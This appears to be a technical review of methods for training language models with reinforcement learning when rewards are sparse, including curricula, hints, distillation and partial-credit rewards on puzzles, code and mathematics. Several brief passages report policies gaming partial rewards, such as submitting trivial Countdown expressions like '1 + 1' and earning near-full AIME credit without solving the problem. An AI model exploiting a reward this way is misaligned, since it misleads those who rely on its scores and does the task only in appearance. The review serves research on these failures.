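A larger model can meet the same barrier on a larger graph. In *Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026), Qwen3-4B-Instruct made 16 attempts at each of 50 graphs with degree 25 and path length 20, and solved none. Choosing a branch at random and following it without error would have solved about half of the graphs, so the model favoured wrong branches. The paper proposes improving the prompt during training, which also leaves the reward unchanged.

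### When easy problems get in the way

In mathematics, training on easy problems can slow progress on hard ones. Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *POPE*, collected problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed to solve in 128 attempts. After training on 256 of them, the model's pass@1 on those problems was 13.6%. With 256 easy problems added to the training set, it was 8.2%, and with about 1,000 added, it was 2.2%.

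The untrained model's pass@1 on the hard problems was 0.6% in the final evaluation, which was enough for ordinary reinforcement learning to begin making progress, unlike on the star graphs. Qu and colleagues attribute the slowdown to "ray interference", in which problems that already earn rewards produce larger policy gradients and so dominate the updates to the shared network.

Similarity between the easy and hard problems matters here too. In an experiment with one of each, an unrelated easy problem greatly slowed learning of the hard one, while a closely related problem did better. Large and small star graphs require the same search, but two competition problems may have little in common. The easy problems did help on a more ordinary test, AIME 2025, where the model's pass@1 was 49.6% after training on hard problems alone and 61.9% with the 1,000 easy ones included.

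### Filtering problems by difficulty

Instead of adding easier problems, a developer can remove those that are unlikely to teach anything. To build GURU, Cheng and colleagues ran a weak model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and a stronger Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters 16 times on each problem. They discarded a problem in any of these cases:

- The weak model solved it at least 15 times, so there was little left to learn.
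- The strong model never solved it, which often meant that the question or reference answer was faulty.
- The weak model did better than the strong one, which suggested a wrong reference answer that the weak model had memorised.

They also dropped mathematics problems that the strong model solved at least 75% of the time if it succeeded on at most 6 more of 16 attempts than the weak model. In science, they required a lead of at least 8. Filtering by difficulty reduced the collection from about 210,000 problems to 92,000.

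In subjects other than science, a problem that the weak model failed all 16 times could still pass the filter if the strong model solved it at least once. The filter therefore removes easy and faulty problems but leaves many that may be too hard for a small policy. A developer training such a policy would also need to measure its success rate on the problems.

Filtering can also lower scores in other domains. Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B for 200 steps on either filtered or unfiltered math problems. With the filtered problems, its best score was higher on AIME 2024 (21.7% versus 15.8%) but lower on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks (73.1% versus 82.3%).

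Success rates change as a policy learns, so a filter applied once goes out of date. *DAPO* (2025) introduced dynamic sampling, which discards groups whose attempts are all right or all wrong and draws new problems until the batch is full. Dynamic sampling was the last of several changes added in training Qwen2.5-32B, and it raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 42% to 50%. The gain might have been different without the other changes. The method requires extra attempts, but the run reached the same accuracy sooner with it.

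Dynamic sampling doesn't make hard problems easier to learn. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) points out that with a fixed group size, dynamic sampling usually discards the hardest problems and trains on those of medium difficulty. If every problem had a success rate of 0.1%, filling one DAPO batch of 512 groups, each with 16 attempts, would take more than 500,000 attempts. Reinforce-Ada instead gives hard problems more attempts and keeps them in training.

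### More attempts at each problem

Larger groups are more likely to contain a rare success, but whether they help depends on how hard the problems are. *Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR* (2026) compares groups of 4, 8 and 16 on easy, medium and hard problems. Larger groups raised pass@256 when the training problems were hard and lowered it when they were easy. With easy problems, the extra successes mostly reinforced familiar solutions.

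*BroRL* (2025) argues for very large groups because they make updates more stable and less likely to reduce the probability of correct answers. But with a fixed total number of attempts, larger groups mean fewer updates. *GlyphBench* (2026) tested this trade-off on the game Snake with 25,600 attempts per run. On the easiest version, groups of 32 reached a final average return of 0.824, compared with 0.585 for groups of 512. Groups of 32 also did better on the two harder versions.

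The benefit of larger groups of attempts can diminish early. *R³L* (2026) recommends groups of 8 after testing 4, 8 and 16 on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. *SALT* (2026) reports diminishing returns for ordinary GRPO as groups grow from 2 to 256, because updates from different attempts increasingly cancel out. No group size will help if the success rate is exactly zero.

A model can also learn from groups in which every attempt failed, without an added measure of partial correctness. *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied the failures that came before a model first solved a problem. These failures had more of their uncertainty near the beginning, where the model still had several likely ways to continue. Its method penalises such failures more heavily than others in the same group, to push the policy towards the alternatives. This raised pass@256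 by 10.0 points on AIME 2024 and 6.6 on AIME 2025.

The model may already have been able to solve the training problems in their analysis. In one short continuation of training, an average of 120 problems changed from unsolved to solved, and 116 changed from solved to unsolved. Many of these changes could be due to chance in sampling. The method may help on problems that a policy occasionally solves but not on one like the hard star graph.

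### Staged curricula

A curriculum changes the mixture of tasks as training proceeds. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning from Easy to Hard Tasks Improves LLM Reasoning*, Parashar, Gui and colleagues (2025) started with easy tasks and gradually phased them out. They found that easy tasks were important at first but led to overfitting if kept in the mixture too long. They also proved that, under certain conditions on how the tasks build on one another, training in stages needs fewer samples than training directly on the hard task.

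Prakash and Buvanesh instead keep the easy graphs in the mixture throughout. A fixed mixture can still act as a curriculum, because the policy at first earns rewards only on the easy tasks and starts learning from the hard ones once it sometimes solves them. Phasing out the easy tasks matters more if they compete with the hard ones, as they did in Qu and colleagues' experiments.

Developers can combine a curriculum with partial credit. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) describes a run with 1,000 tasks on software repositories followed by 700 slightly harder terminal tasks. The agent gets partial credit for meeting new requirements but no reward if it breaks any existing behaviour that the tests cover. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) changes the reward in stages instead, starting with partial credit for passing some of the tests and then switching to the exact reward.

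### Part of the solution in the prompt

A hint makes a problem easier without replacing it. Suppose a solution has two halves, and the policy gets each right once in 1,000 attempts. It will produce the whole solution about once in a million attempts, but if the prompt supplies the first half, the policy will succeed once in 1,000. Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) proved in *QuestA* that, more generally, suitable hints reduce the required number of attempts to roughly its square root.

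They tested the idea on Nemotron-1.5B, a small model that was already good at mathematics. They selected hard problems from a collection with solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 and put the first half of each solution in the prompt. After 100 training steps they cut the hint to the first quarter and trained for another 1,900 steps. The reward was still 1 only for a correct final answer in the right format.

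| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 61.8% | 49.5% | 31.6% |
| Hints of one half throughout | 67.2% | 59.4% | 39.2% |
| Hints of one half, then one quarter | 72.5% | 62.3% | 41.7% |

HMMT is a mathematics tournament run by Harvard and MIT students. The tests contained no hints, so the policy had not simply learned to rely on hints. The number of AIME 2025 problems it failed in all 32 attempts fell from six to three. Adding a final stage without hints brought no significant improvement.

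The comparison with the starting model includes the effect of 2,000 steps of extra training. Li and colleagues also ran ordinary reinforcement learning on hard problems without hints. This improved pass@k, but the model learned much more slowly. Training on easy problems alone lowered pass@k at large k.

Qu and colleagues used the openings of human-written solutions as hints. For each problem, they chose the shortest opening that let the model succeed at least once, or a random short one if none did. They then trained on equal numbers of problems with and without hints. The table gives pass@16 on the hard training problems, tested without hints.

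| Training problems | Without hints | With hints |
|---|---|---|
| 256 hard | 32.9% | 42.5% |
| 256 hard and 256 easy | 23.8% | 38.9% |
| 256 hard and about 1,000 easy | 25.1% | 36.4% |

Hints removed most of the damage done by the easy problems. Qu and colleagues think the policy first learns to finish a solution from a promising point, and then only has to learn to reach a similar point by itself. Reasoning models often go back over earlier steps, so the guided attempts also give them practice near the start of the problem. To test this, the researchers told the model not to repeat or rephrase any of the hint. It then did better on problems with hints and worse on problems without them, which supports their explanation.

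A fixed hint may reveal too much for one policy and too little for another. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a second model to write hints after reading the problem, the reference solution and one of the policy's failed attempts. The second model is rewarded for hints that lead to a mix of correct and incorrect attempts within a group and are likely to improve the policy's unaided attempts. Baidu also uses hints in large-scale development. Its *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes adding partial reasoning to hard problems and gradually withdrawing it as the model improves.

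### Supervised warm starts

Supervised training on worked solutions can raise a policy's success rate before reinforcement learning begins. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) write in a blog post that this kind of warm start, using a stronger model's solutions, also helped with the star graphs. They left it out of the main comparison because they wanted to study cases where a warm start isn't possible. They also warn that a warm start biases the later reinforcement learning towards the kinds of solution in the supervised data.

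The source of the solutions matters. When Qu and colleagues trained their model to imitate the human-written solutions, it scored 2.0% pass@1 on the hard problems, compared with 13.6% after reinforcement learning alone. Training it to imitate the opening of a human solution followed by its own successful ending gave 5.1%. Reinforcement learning after the warm start solved hardly any more of the hard problems than it did without one. The same solutions helped when given as hints, so their content was not the problem. A polished human solution is very different from a model's long reasoning, and imitating it seems to have disrupted the way the model normally solves problems.

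### Distillation from a stronger model

Distillation avoids much of this mismatch by training a small "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" that already reasons at length. *DeepSeek-R1* compares distillation with direct reinforcement learning, using two models built from Qwen2.5-32B. One received more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and science, while the other received only supervised training on 800,000 examples produced with R1.

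| Training | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
| Distillation | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |

DAPO later improved on DeepSeek's reinforcement-learning run, reaching 50% on AIME 2024 from the same base model in half as many steps. That is still more than 22 points below the distilled model of the same size. The distilled 7-billion-parameter model scored 55.5%, compared with 22.3% for DeepSeek's reinforcement-learning run on Qwen2-Math-7B, though the two started from different models.

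These comparisons don't include the resources used to train the teacher. R1 learned through reinforcement learning, starting from a base model large enough to earn rewards. In distillation, a more capable model therefore finds the successful solutions, and the small model learns from them.

A student can also learn from a teacher through on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own answer to a problem and training moves its probabilities for each token towards the teacher's. This gives the student a signal throughout the response, even if every attempt is wrong. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes training six smaller models, with 0.6 billion to 30 billion parameters, by ordinary distillation and then on-policy distillation. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), on-policy distillation in the Qwen3 project reached 74.4% on AIME 2024 with 1,800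 GPU-hours, while reinforcement learning reached 67.6% with 17,920.

The teacher can be weaker than the student. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) trains a small model with reinforcement learning, measures how its token probabilities change, and applies a similar change to a larger model. Reinforcement learning took about 160 hours on 32 GPUs for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 320 hours for a 7-billion-parameter one, while the transfer took about 4 hours on 8 GPUs. In a test with Qwen3 models, the larger model reached 63.5% on AIME 2025, the same as with direct reinforcement learning. But the small model has to receive rewards first, so the method saves computing power without solving the sparse-reward problem.

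### When these methods are unavailable

Easier puzzles are simple to produce when a program generates them. A Sudoku generator, for example, can leave in more digits, which gives away part of the solution. ARC tasks are harder to adjust because each has its own hidden rule. A developer can shrink the grid or show more examples, but the policy still has to discover the rule, and training on simpler rules may not teach it to discover harder ones. Even a full range of difficulties helps only if the policy sometimes solves the easiest tasks, because otherwise it gets no reward to learn from.

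Hints require a worked solution, but many puzzle collections contain only final answers. A developer could reveal some cells of an ARC answer, but that may help the policy fill in the rest without inferring the rule. Qu and colleagues also expect hints to fail when a model lacks the knowledge to use them.

Distillation needs a teacher that can solve the task, or has at least learned something the student has not. The developer of the strongest available model may have no such teacher. Starting from a larger model is not an option if the finished model must be small enough to run on limited hardware, though a larger model could still serve as the teacher.

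## Whether partial credit leads to complete solutions

A policy that solves every puzzle gets the highest possible score under both cell accuracy and exact match. When a policy cannot yet determine the answer, the two rewards can favour different guesses, and the guess with the most correct cells on average may never be completely correct.

### A guess that is never right

Suppose an answer has three cells, each 0 or 1, and a model has narrowed it down to 110, 101 or 011, with chances of 34%, 33% and 33%. The model can submit one of these or a blend of all three.

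| Submitted answer | Average cell accuracy | Chance of a complete solution |
|---|---|---|
| 110 | 0.56 | 34% |
| 101 or 011 | 0.55 | 33% |
| 111 | 0.67 | 0% |

The answer 110 gets all three cells right 34% of the time and one cell right otherwise, so its average cell accuracy is 0.34 + 0.66/3, or 0.56. The blend 111 has one wrong cell whichever candidate is correct, so it always scores 0.67. Cell accuracy favours the most likely value for each cell taken separately, which here is always 1, while exact match favours the most likely whole answer.

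With cell accuracy as the reward, GRPO would push the model towards the blend, 111. Suppose it trains on many such puzzles, with the three answers correct in those proportions, and each group of four attempts contains 110, 101, 011 and 111 once each. The correct attempt gets an advantage of about 1.51, the blend 0.30 and the other two −0.90 each. Averaged over all the puzzles, the advantage is about −0.08 for 110, −0.11 for 101 and 011, and 0.30 for 111. With exact match as the reward, the averages are about 0.21 for 110, 0.18 for 101 and 011, and −0.58 for 111.

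A bonus for complete solutions can reverse this. In this example, 110 gets a higher average reward than 111 if the bonus is above about 0.31. The conflict also disappears if the model can work out which answer is right. A Sudoku's clues determine every cell, so a model that reasons far enough doesn't need to hedge. A small model that can't get that far has to guess, and rewarding cell accuracy then encourages it to hedge.

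### When easy tests outnumber hard ones

In programming, the share of tests passed can serve as partial credit, as cell accuracy does. *Beyond Binary* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared this reward with a pass-or-fail reward by training Qwen3-8B on about 7,400 competition problems, with an average of 104 tests each. The model made 10 attempts at each problem. In the main comparison, each attempt could include up to four versions of the program, with test feedback between versions.

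Under the pass-or-fail reward, 60 to 70% of groups had identical rewards, so the model learned nothing from them. Rewarding the share of tests passed made such groups much less common. But the resulting policy solved 29.4% of problems from the competition site Codeforces, compared with 31.6% for the pass-or-fail policy. It was also slightly behind on two other test sets and slightly ahead on two more.

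Wang and colleagues blame cardinality bias, their term for easy tests determining most of the reward because most tests are easy. For 53% of the training problems, the untrained model passed more than nine in ten of the tests at a rate above 80% per test. The problem arises when there are many tests that most attempts pass and some fail. A test that every attempt passes does no harm, because subtracting the group average cancels its contribution.

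Their example has 100 easy tests and 10 hard ones. Program A passes 90 easy tests and no hard ones, while program B passes 50 easy tests and 5 hard ones. By share of tests passed, A scores 0.82 and B scores 0.50. Giving each hard test about 4.5 times the weight of an easy one still leaves A ahead, by 13.5 to 10.85, because there are so many easy tests. The correction also divides by the number of tests of similar difficulty:

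$$w_j = \frac{e^{-\alpha\rho_j}}{N(\rho_j)+\delta}$$

Here $w_j$ is the weight of test $j$, $\rho_j$ is the share of the group's programs that pass it, and $N(\rho_j)$ is a smoothed count of the tests with a similar pass rate. The setting $\alpha$, which was 2, controls how much extra weight hard tests get, and $\delta$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With these weights, A scores about 0.14 and B about 0.41.

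B fails half of the easy tests, so it isn't obviously closer to a working program. The argument for the correction therefore depends on the training results. In the table, the "adjusted" pass-or-fail reward is slightly lower for a solution that took more versions to reach.

| Reward | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 30.5% | 31.6% |
| Share of tests passed | 29.6% | 29.4% |
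| Corrected partial credit | 31.1% | 37.6% |
| Adjusted pass or fail | 30.6% | 34.7% |
| Adjusted pass or fail, plus share of tests passed | 32.0% | 35.8% |
| Adjusted pass or fail, plus corrected partial credit | 33.1% | 40.4% |

Rewarding the plain share of tests passed made little difference. It lowered the Codeforces score by about two points when used as the only reward and raised it by about one when combined with a reward for passing every test. The corrected version raised it by almost six. With a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, the best combination also outperformed ordinary pass-or-fail training on Codeforces, scoring 32.5% compared with 29.6%.

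These runs did not divide advantages by the spread of the group's rewards. When Wang and colleagues restored that step, the best Codeforces result fell from 40.4% to 38.1%. This drop fits the earlier calculation, in which dividing by the spread turns even a tiny difference in reward into a full-sized update.

### The same success rate with different failures

Partial credit can also change how a model fails while barely changing its success rate. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B to disprove false mathematical statements, each made by removing one condition from a true theorem. As a simple illustration, the theorem that every prime number greater than 2 is odd becomes false without "greater than 2", because the even prime 2 is a counterexample.

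A program checks whether the proposed counterexample meets each remaining condition and whether it breaks the conclusion. The two rewards use these checks differently:

| Proposed counterexample | Prime | Breaks the conclusion | Dense reward | Sparse reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Yes | Yes | 1.00 | 1 |
| 4 | No | Yes | 0.75 | 1 |
| 7 | Yes | No | 0.35 | 0 |

The dense reward gives up to 0.25 for meeting the conditions, 0.65 for breaking the conclusion and 0.10 for the right format. The sparse reward depends only on the conclusion, so it isn't a true exact-match reward. For example, the number 4 gets full marks even though it isn't prime. Both rewards subtract 1 for an answer that the program can't read.

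In one pair of runs, the success rates were 50.2% with the dense reward and 49.7% with the sparse one, a difference of one problem out of 201. Over four pairs, the averages were 49% and 46%, a difference too small to show which reward was better on a test of this size. The model already solved about 35% of problems after supervised training, so it succeeded often enough for the sparse reward to work, and partial credit could add little.

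The failures differed more. In the first pair of runs, the model gave up on 2% of the false statements after dense training and 10% after sparse training. Giving up is the right response to a true theorem, which has no counterexample, so Zouak and colleagues also tested 347 true theorems with the same kind of prompt. Over four runs, the densely trained models recognised an average of 33% as true, and the sparsely trained models 66%. The gap almost vanished when the prompt asked directly whether the theorem was true or false.

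They attribute the gap to the dense reward's credit for meeting conditions, which means a failed counterexample earns a higher reward than no counterexample. But the dense reward also subtracted 0.30 for giving up, and the sparse reward did not, so the penalty may explain some or all of the gap.

### A sentence the model almost never writes

Partial credit should matter more when complete solutions are very rare. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, tested this by training models to produce a particular film quotation, 68 characters long. The exact reward paid only for responses that contained the quotation, with a deduction for extra text. The dense reward used edit distance $D$, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn the response into the quotation:

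$$r = \max\!\left(0,\;1-\frac{D}{n}\right)$$

where $n$ is the length of the response or the quotation, whichever is longer. The table shows how often each model produced the quotation.

| Model | Before training | After exact reward | After edit-distance reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.3% | 0.7% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.5% | 10.0% | 48.8% |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.5% | 99.9% | More than 98% |

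The two middle rows are the clearest evidence in this literature that partial credit can help a model succeed when it fails with a sparse reward alone. Qwen2-7B started at 3.5% and succeeded without partial credit. The largest model, which never produced the quotation, failed with both rewards.

Clay and colleagues treat the Qwen3-8B result as confirmation that a model can't learn what it never produces. That explains the failure with the exact reward, but edit distance can still score some wrong sentences higher than others. Perhaps the model's likely responses all scored about the same, in which case the limit that Razin and colleagues proved would apply and the gradient would be close to zero with the edit-distance reward too. Long responses could have had this effect, since a response of 1,000 characters can score at most 0.068 even if it contains the whole quotation.

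Edit distance also gives very little extra reward for a perfect copy. A copy with one wrong letter scores 0.985, only 0.015 less than a perfect one. Once supervised training had raised Qwen3-1.7B's success rate to 14%, training with the exact reward produced more perfect copies than training with edit distance.

The same researchers then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a single AIME problem about counting the whole-number solutions to an equation. The answer is 117, which the model gave in 3.9% of 128 attempts before training. Training with an exact reward raised this to 10.2%, and training with a dense reward raised it to 92.2%.

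This dense reward was only partly rule-based. A program gave 1 for the answer 117 and 0.6 for 118, which comes from counting one solution twice. For other answers, a 32-billion-parameter language model checked for five steps of the solution, worth 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.25. Later steps earned more to encourage the policy to continue, and the reward deducted points for repeating itself without making progress. Training and testing used the same problem, so the result shows that partial credit can make a rare solution common, but not that the model got better at other problems.

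Another version of the model began with supervised training that suppressed the correct answer. Its success rate stayed at zero with both rewards, but its average score under the dense reward rose to about 0.6. An attempt can earn 0.6 by answering 118, or by giving all five steps followed by some other wrong answer. In either case, the policy had learned to collect nearly all the available partial credit without ever solving the problem.

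### Sudoku, mazes and ARC grids

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SSL*, compared three rewards on grid puzzles, using Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. The binary reward gave credit only for a complete solution, and the cell reward counted matching cells. Their method, Sweet Spot Learning, added coarser partial credit to the binary reward.

For a 9 by 9 Sudoku, the reward scores each 3 by 3 box separately. A box with seven to nine correct digits earns 1, a box with four to six earns 2/3, and any other box earns 1/3. The average over the nine boxes is multiplied by 0.2, and a complete solution earns 1 additional point. A grid with two wrong digits in every box can therefore earn the full 0.2, while a solved grid earns 1.2. Differences within a tier don't affect the score, which is meant to keep lucky guesses in one or two cells from influencing the model's updates.

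| Model and reward | Sudoku | Maze | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, binary | 15.5% | 55.8% | 28.3% | 14.9% |
| 3B, cells | 17.3% | 62.3% | 30.9% | 17.9% |
| 3B, tiers | 31.0% | 72.5% | 33.3% | 20.3% |
| 7B, binary | 44.7% | 85.7% | 52.8% | 39.0% |
| 7B, cells | 45.0% | 85.9% | 53.7% | 38.4% |
| 7B, tiers | 45.4% | 86.6% | 58.2% | 40.3% |

Counting cells improved the smaller model's results on every task, by 1.8 to 6.5 points, but changed the larger model's results by less than a point. This would be expected if partial credit mainly makes up for a lack of complete solutions, since the larger model presumably solved more puzzles from the start.

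The tiers did better still and doubled the small model's Sudoku score. If the cell reward did not include the extra point for a complete solution, that point may account for some of the difference.

However, the scores may not count complete grids. Wu and colleagues call the measure only "accuracy". Much larger models did poorly on ARC-AGI-2 when it appeared in 2025, so it would be surprising if a 7-billion-parameter model solved about 40% of it. If accuracy means the share of correct cells, the test favours rewards that count cells, and the table gives little evidence about complete solutions.

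*Bootstrapped Mixed Rewards for RL Post-Training* (Gupta and Gupta, 2025) reports the share of zebra puzzles that a model solved completely, so its measure is not open to the same doubt. Gupta and Gupta trained a tiny four-layer model from scratch on solutions whose steps were in random order. It solved 27.9% of puzzles after this training and 32.6% after GRPO with an exact reward.

They then added a reward for filling in the cells in the same order as a program that solves the puzzles by deduction. A cell earns 1 if it is in the same position in both sequences, 1/2 if it is one place off, 1/3 if it is two places off, and so on. This encourages the model to fill in a cell when the earlier ones make it possible to deduce. It isn't partial credit for the answer, because the model can earn it even if all the digits are wrong.

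| Exact reward's share of the total | Order reward's share | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 32.6% |
| 99% | 1% | 36.3% |
| 95% | 5% | 35.2% |
| 90% | 10% | 35.5% |
| 75% | 25% | 35.5% |

Gupta and Gupta set the shares by scaling the rewards according to their averages before GRPO began. The size of the order reward made little difference, possibly because GRPO usually divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. When all eight attempts at a puzzle failed, the order reward determined every advantage, whether its share was 1% or 25%. At the starting success rate, all eight attempts would fail in about 7% of groups if every puzzle were equally hard, and in more if difficulty varied.

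### Small trials on Countdown

Three student projects tried different kinds of partial credit on Countdown, the arithmetic puzzle described earlier. After a supervised warm start, all three trained Qwen2.5-0.5B with RLOO, an algorithm that, like GRPO, compares attempts at the same problem. The ordinary reward was 1 for a correct expression and 0.1 for a wrong one in a readable format.

One project added a small bonus to the reward for each legal arithmetic step and deducted the same amount for each illegal one. Compared with the ordinary reward, this raised pass@1 from 50% to 60% and pass@16 from 70% to 74%. Choosing problems by difficulty while keeping the ordinary reward raised pass@1 to only 54%, and combining the two methods also gave 54%. The difficulty-based selection stayed close to uniform sampling, so this was a weak test of that method.

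In another project, the model wrote each solution as a short program. Half of the reward depended on reaching the target, and the rest on whether the program had the right format, ran and used the right numbers. Pass@1 rose from 55% to 61%, but pass@16 fell from 78% to 72%. The policy wrote runnable programs more than 99% of the time and seems to have settled on fewer ways to solve each problem. The new prompt may also have contributed, since the ordinary policy reasoned in free text.

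The third project had the opposite result. It rewarded a wrong expression for its similarity to the nearest valid solution, measured by how many numbers and operators would have to change. Pass@1 was 54.0%, compared with 57.8% for the ordinary reward, but pass@16 was almost five points higher, and the policy tried a wider range of expressions. An early version of the reward did not check the numbers, and the policy learned to submit trivial expressions such as 1 + 1.

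All three projects tested their models on only 50 problems, so the difference between 60% and 54% is three problems. The third repeated its comparison on 400 problems and got the same ranking, with a smaller gap in pass@1. It also trained models on puzzles with five numbers instead of three or four. On these, only training with partial credit improved on the supervised model. The policy trained with the ordinary reward ended up earning little more than the 0.1 for format.

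### Making complete solutions count most

A developer can combine the two kinds of reward so that partial credit matters mainly when nothing better is available. Barbadillo (2025), in *Iteration 24. Using RL to improve BARC induction model*, designed such a reward for an 8-billion-parameter model that solves ARC tasks by writing Python programs. A program that produces valid grids earns

$$r = 1 + 8g + s$$

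where $g$ is the share of grids that the program gets completely right and $s$ is its score for individual pixels. Programs that produce no valid grid earn 0 or less. Barbadillo suspected that pixel accuracy alone would lead the policy to a dead end, and used it only to break ties.

How well this works under GRPO depends on whether any program in the group solves the task. Suppose one program out of four solves everything and earns 10, and the others get no grid right but have pixel scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. The advantages are about 1.73, −0.54, −0.57 and −0.62, nearly the same as under exact match. If all four fail, with pixel scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, the advantages are about 1.26, 0.63, −0.63 and −1.26. Pixel scores then determine the whole update, despite their small weight, and a program that just copies the input could receive the highest advantage.

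After 8,400 training steps, the share of ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks that the model solved at least once in 480 attempts rose from 22.25% to 27%. The share of single attempts that got the test grids right rose more in relative terms, from 1.7% to 5.8%, along with the average pixel score, which rose from 40% to 55%.

No comparable run used an exact-match reward, so it is unclear whether giving credit for correct pixels helped. It may not have been needed, because about 11% of the untrained model's attempts at the training tasks already got the test grids right. At that rate, roughly 85% of groups of 16 attempts would contain at least one success, though the true share would be lower because some tasks were much harder than others. In several of the longer runs, the model also collapsed into repeating phrases, and simplifying the reward did not prevent this.

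### Switching to the exact reward

Another compromise is to train with partial credit until the policy starts to succeed and then switch to exact match. *RL Grokking Recipe* does this for programming problems. The switch removes any incentive to keep improving failed attempts, but it works only if the policy already produces some complete solutions.

The earlier Sudoku calculation roughly indicates when to switch from partial credit to exact match. With eight blanks, exact match gives a stronger incentive than partial credit to improve each blank once the policy solves about 9% of puzzles. At that rate, about 78% of groups of 16 contain both successes and failures, so the exact reward is no longer sparse. Training with edit distance took Qwen3-1.7B well past this point, to 48.8%, where an exact reward would have had plenty of perfect copies to reinforce.

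Switching too late can be as bad as never having used partial credit. If the policy in the three-cell example has learned to answer 111 every time, exact match gives every attempt zero and the policy does not change. The AIME model with a score of 0.6 and no correct answers would have the same problem. The share of complete solutions on the training puzzles is therefore a better basis for deciding when to switch than a fixed number of steps. With PPO, the value network would also have to learn to predict returns under the new reward.

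Adding a large bonus for complete solutions has much the same effect without a separate stage. The bonus outweighs partial credit on each puzzle once the policy starts to solve it, so the policy can still get partial credit on hard puzzles after it has begun to solve easy ones. The drawback is that the policy also keeps earning partial credit on puzzles where its best-scoring answer is a blend or a copy. None of the comparisons above tests a switch against a constant bonus.

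### What separates the cases

How much partial credit helped depended largely on the starting success rate. It helped most when successes were rare but not absent, as in Countdown with five numbers and the film quotation with the two smallest models. The terminal agent T1 may be another example, since its earlier training with a binary reward never improved on the supervised model. Partial credit made little difference to the counterexample model, which already succeeded about a third of the time.

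Rarity isn't enough, because a higher partial score also has to lead towards a solution. In the AIME problem, each step made the next one possible, and later steps earned more credit. Passing a few more easy tests, by contrast, may require no progress on the idea needed to pass the hard ones. The correction in Wang and colleagues' experiment helped because it moved credit to tests that few programs passed. The copying trap on ARC grids is a more extreme case of partial credit that doesn't lead towards a solution.

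The last step to a complete solution must also earn a substantial reward. Sweet Spot Learning gives a solved Sudoku at least six times the reward of any failed one, and the best programming results came from adding a reward for passing every test. The edit-distance reward rose by only 0.015 when the final letter was corrected, and it fell behind the exact-match reward once the model could already produce the quotation fairly often. But a large final reward doesn't help a policy that never reaches it. The suppressed AIME model would have gained 0.4 by changing 118 to 117, but it never did so during training.
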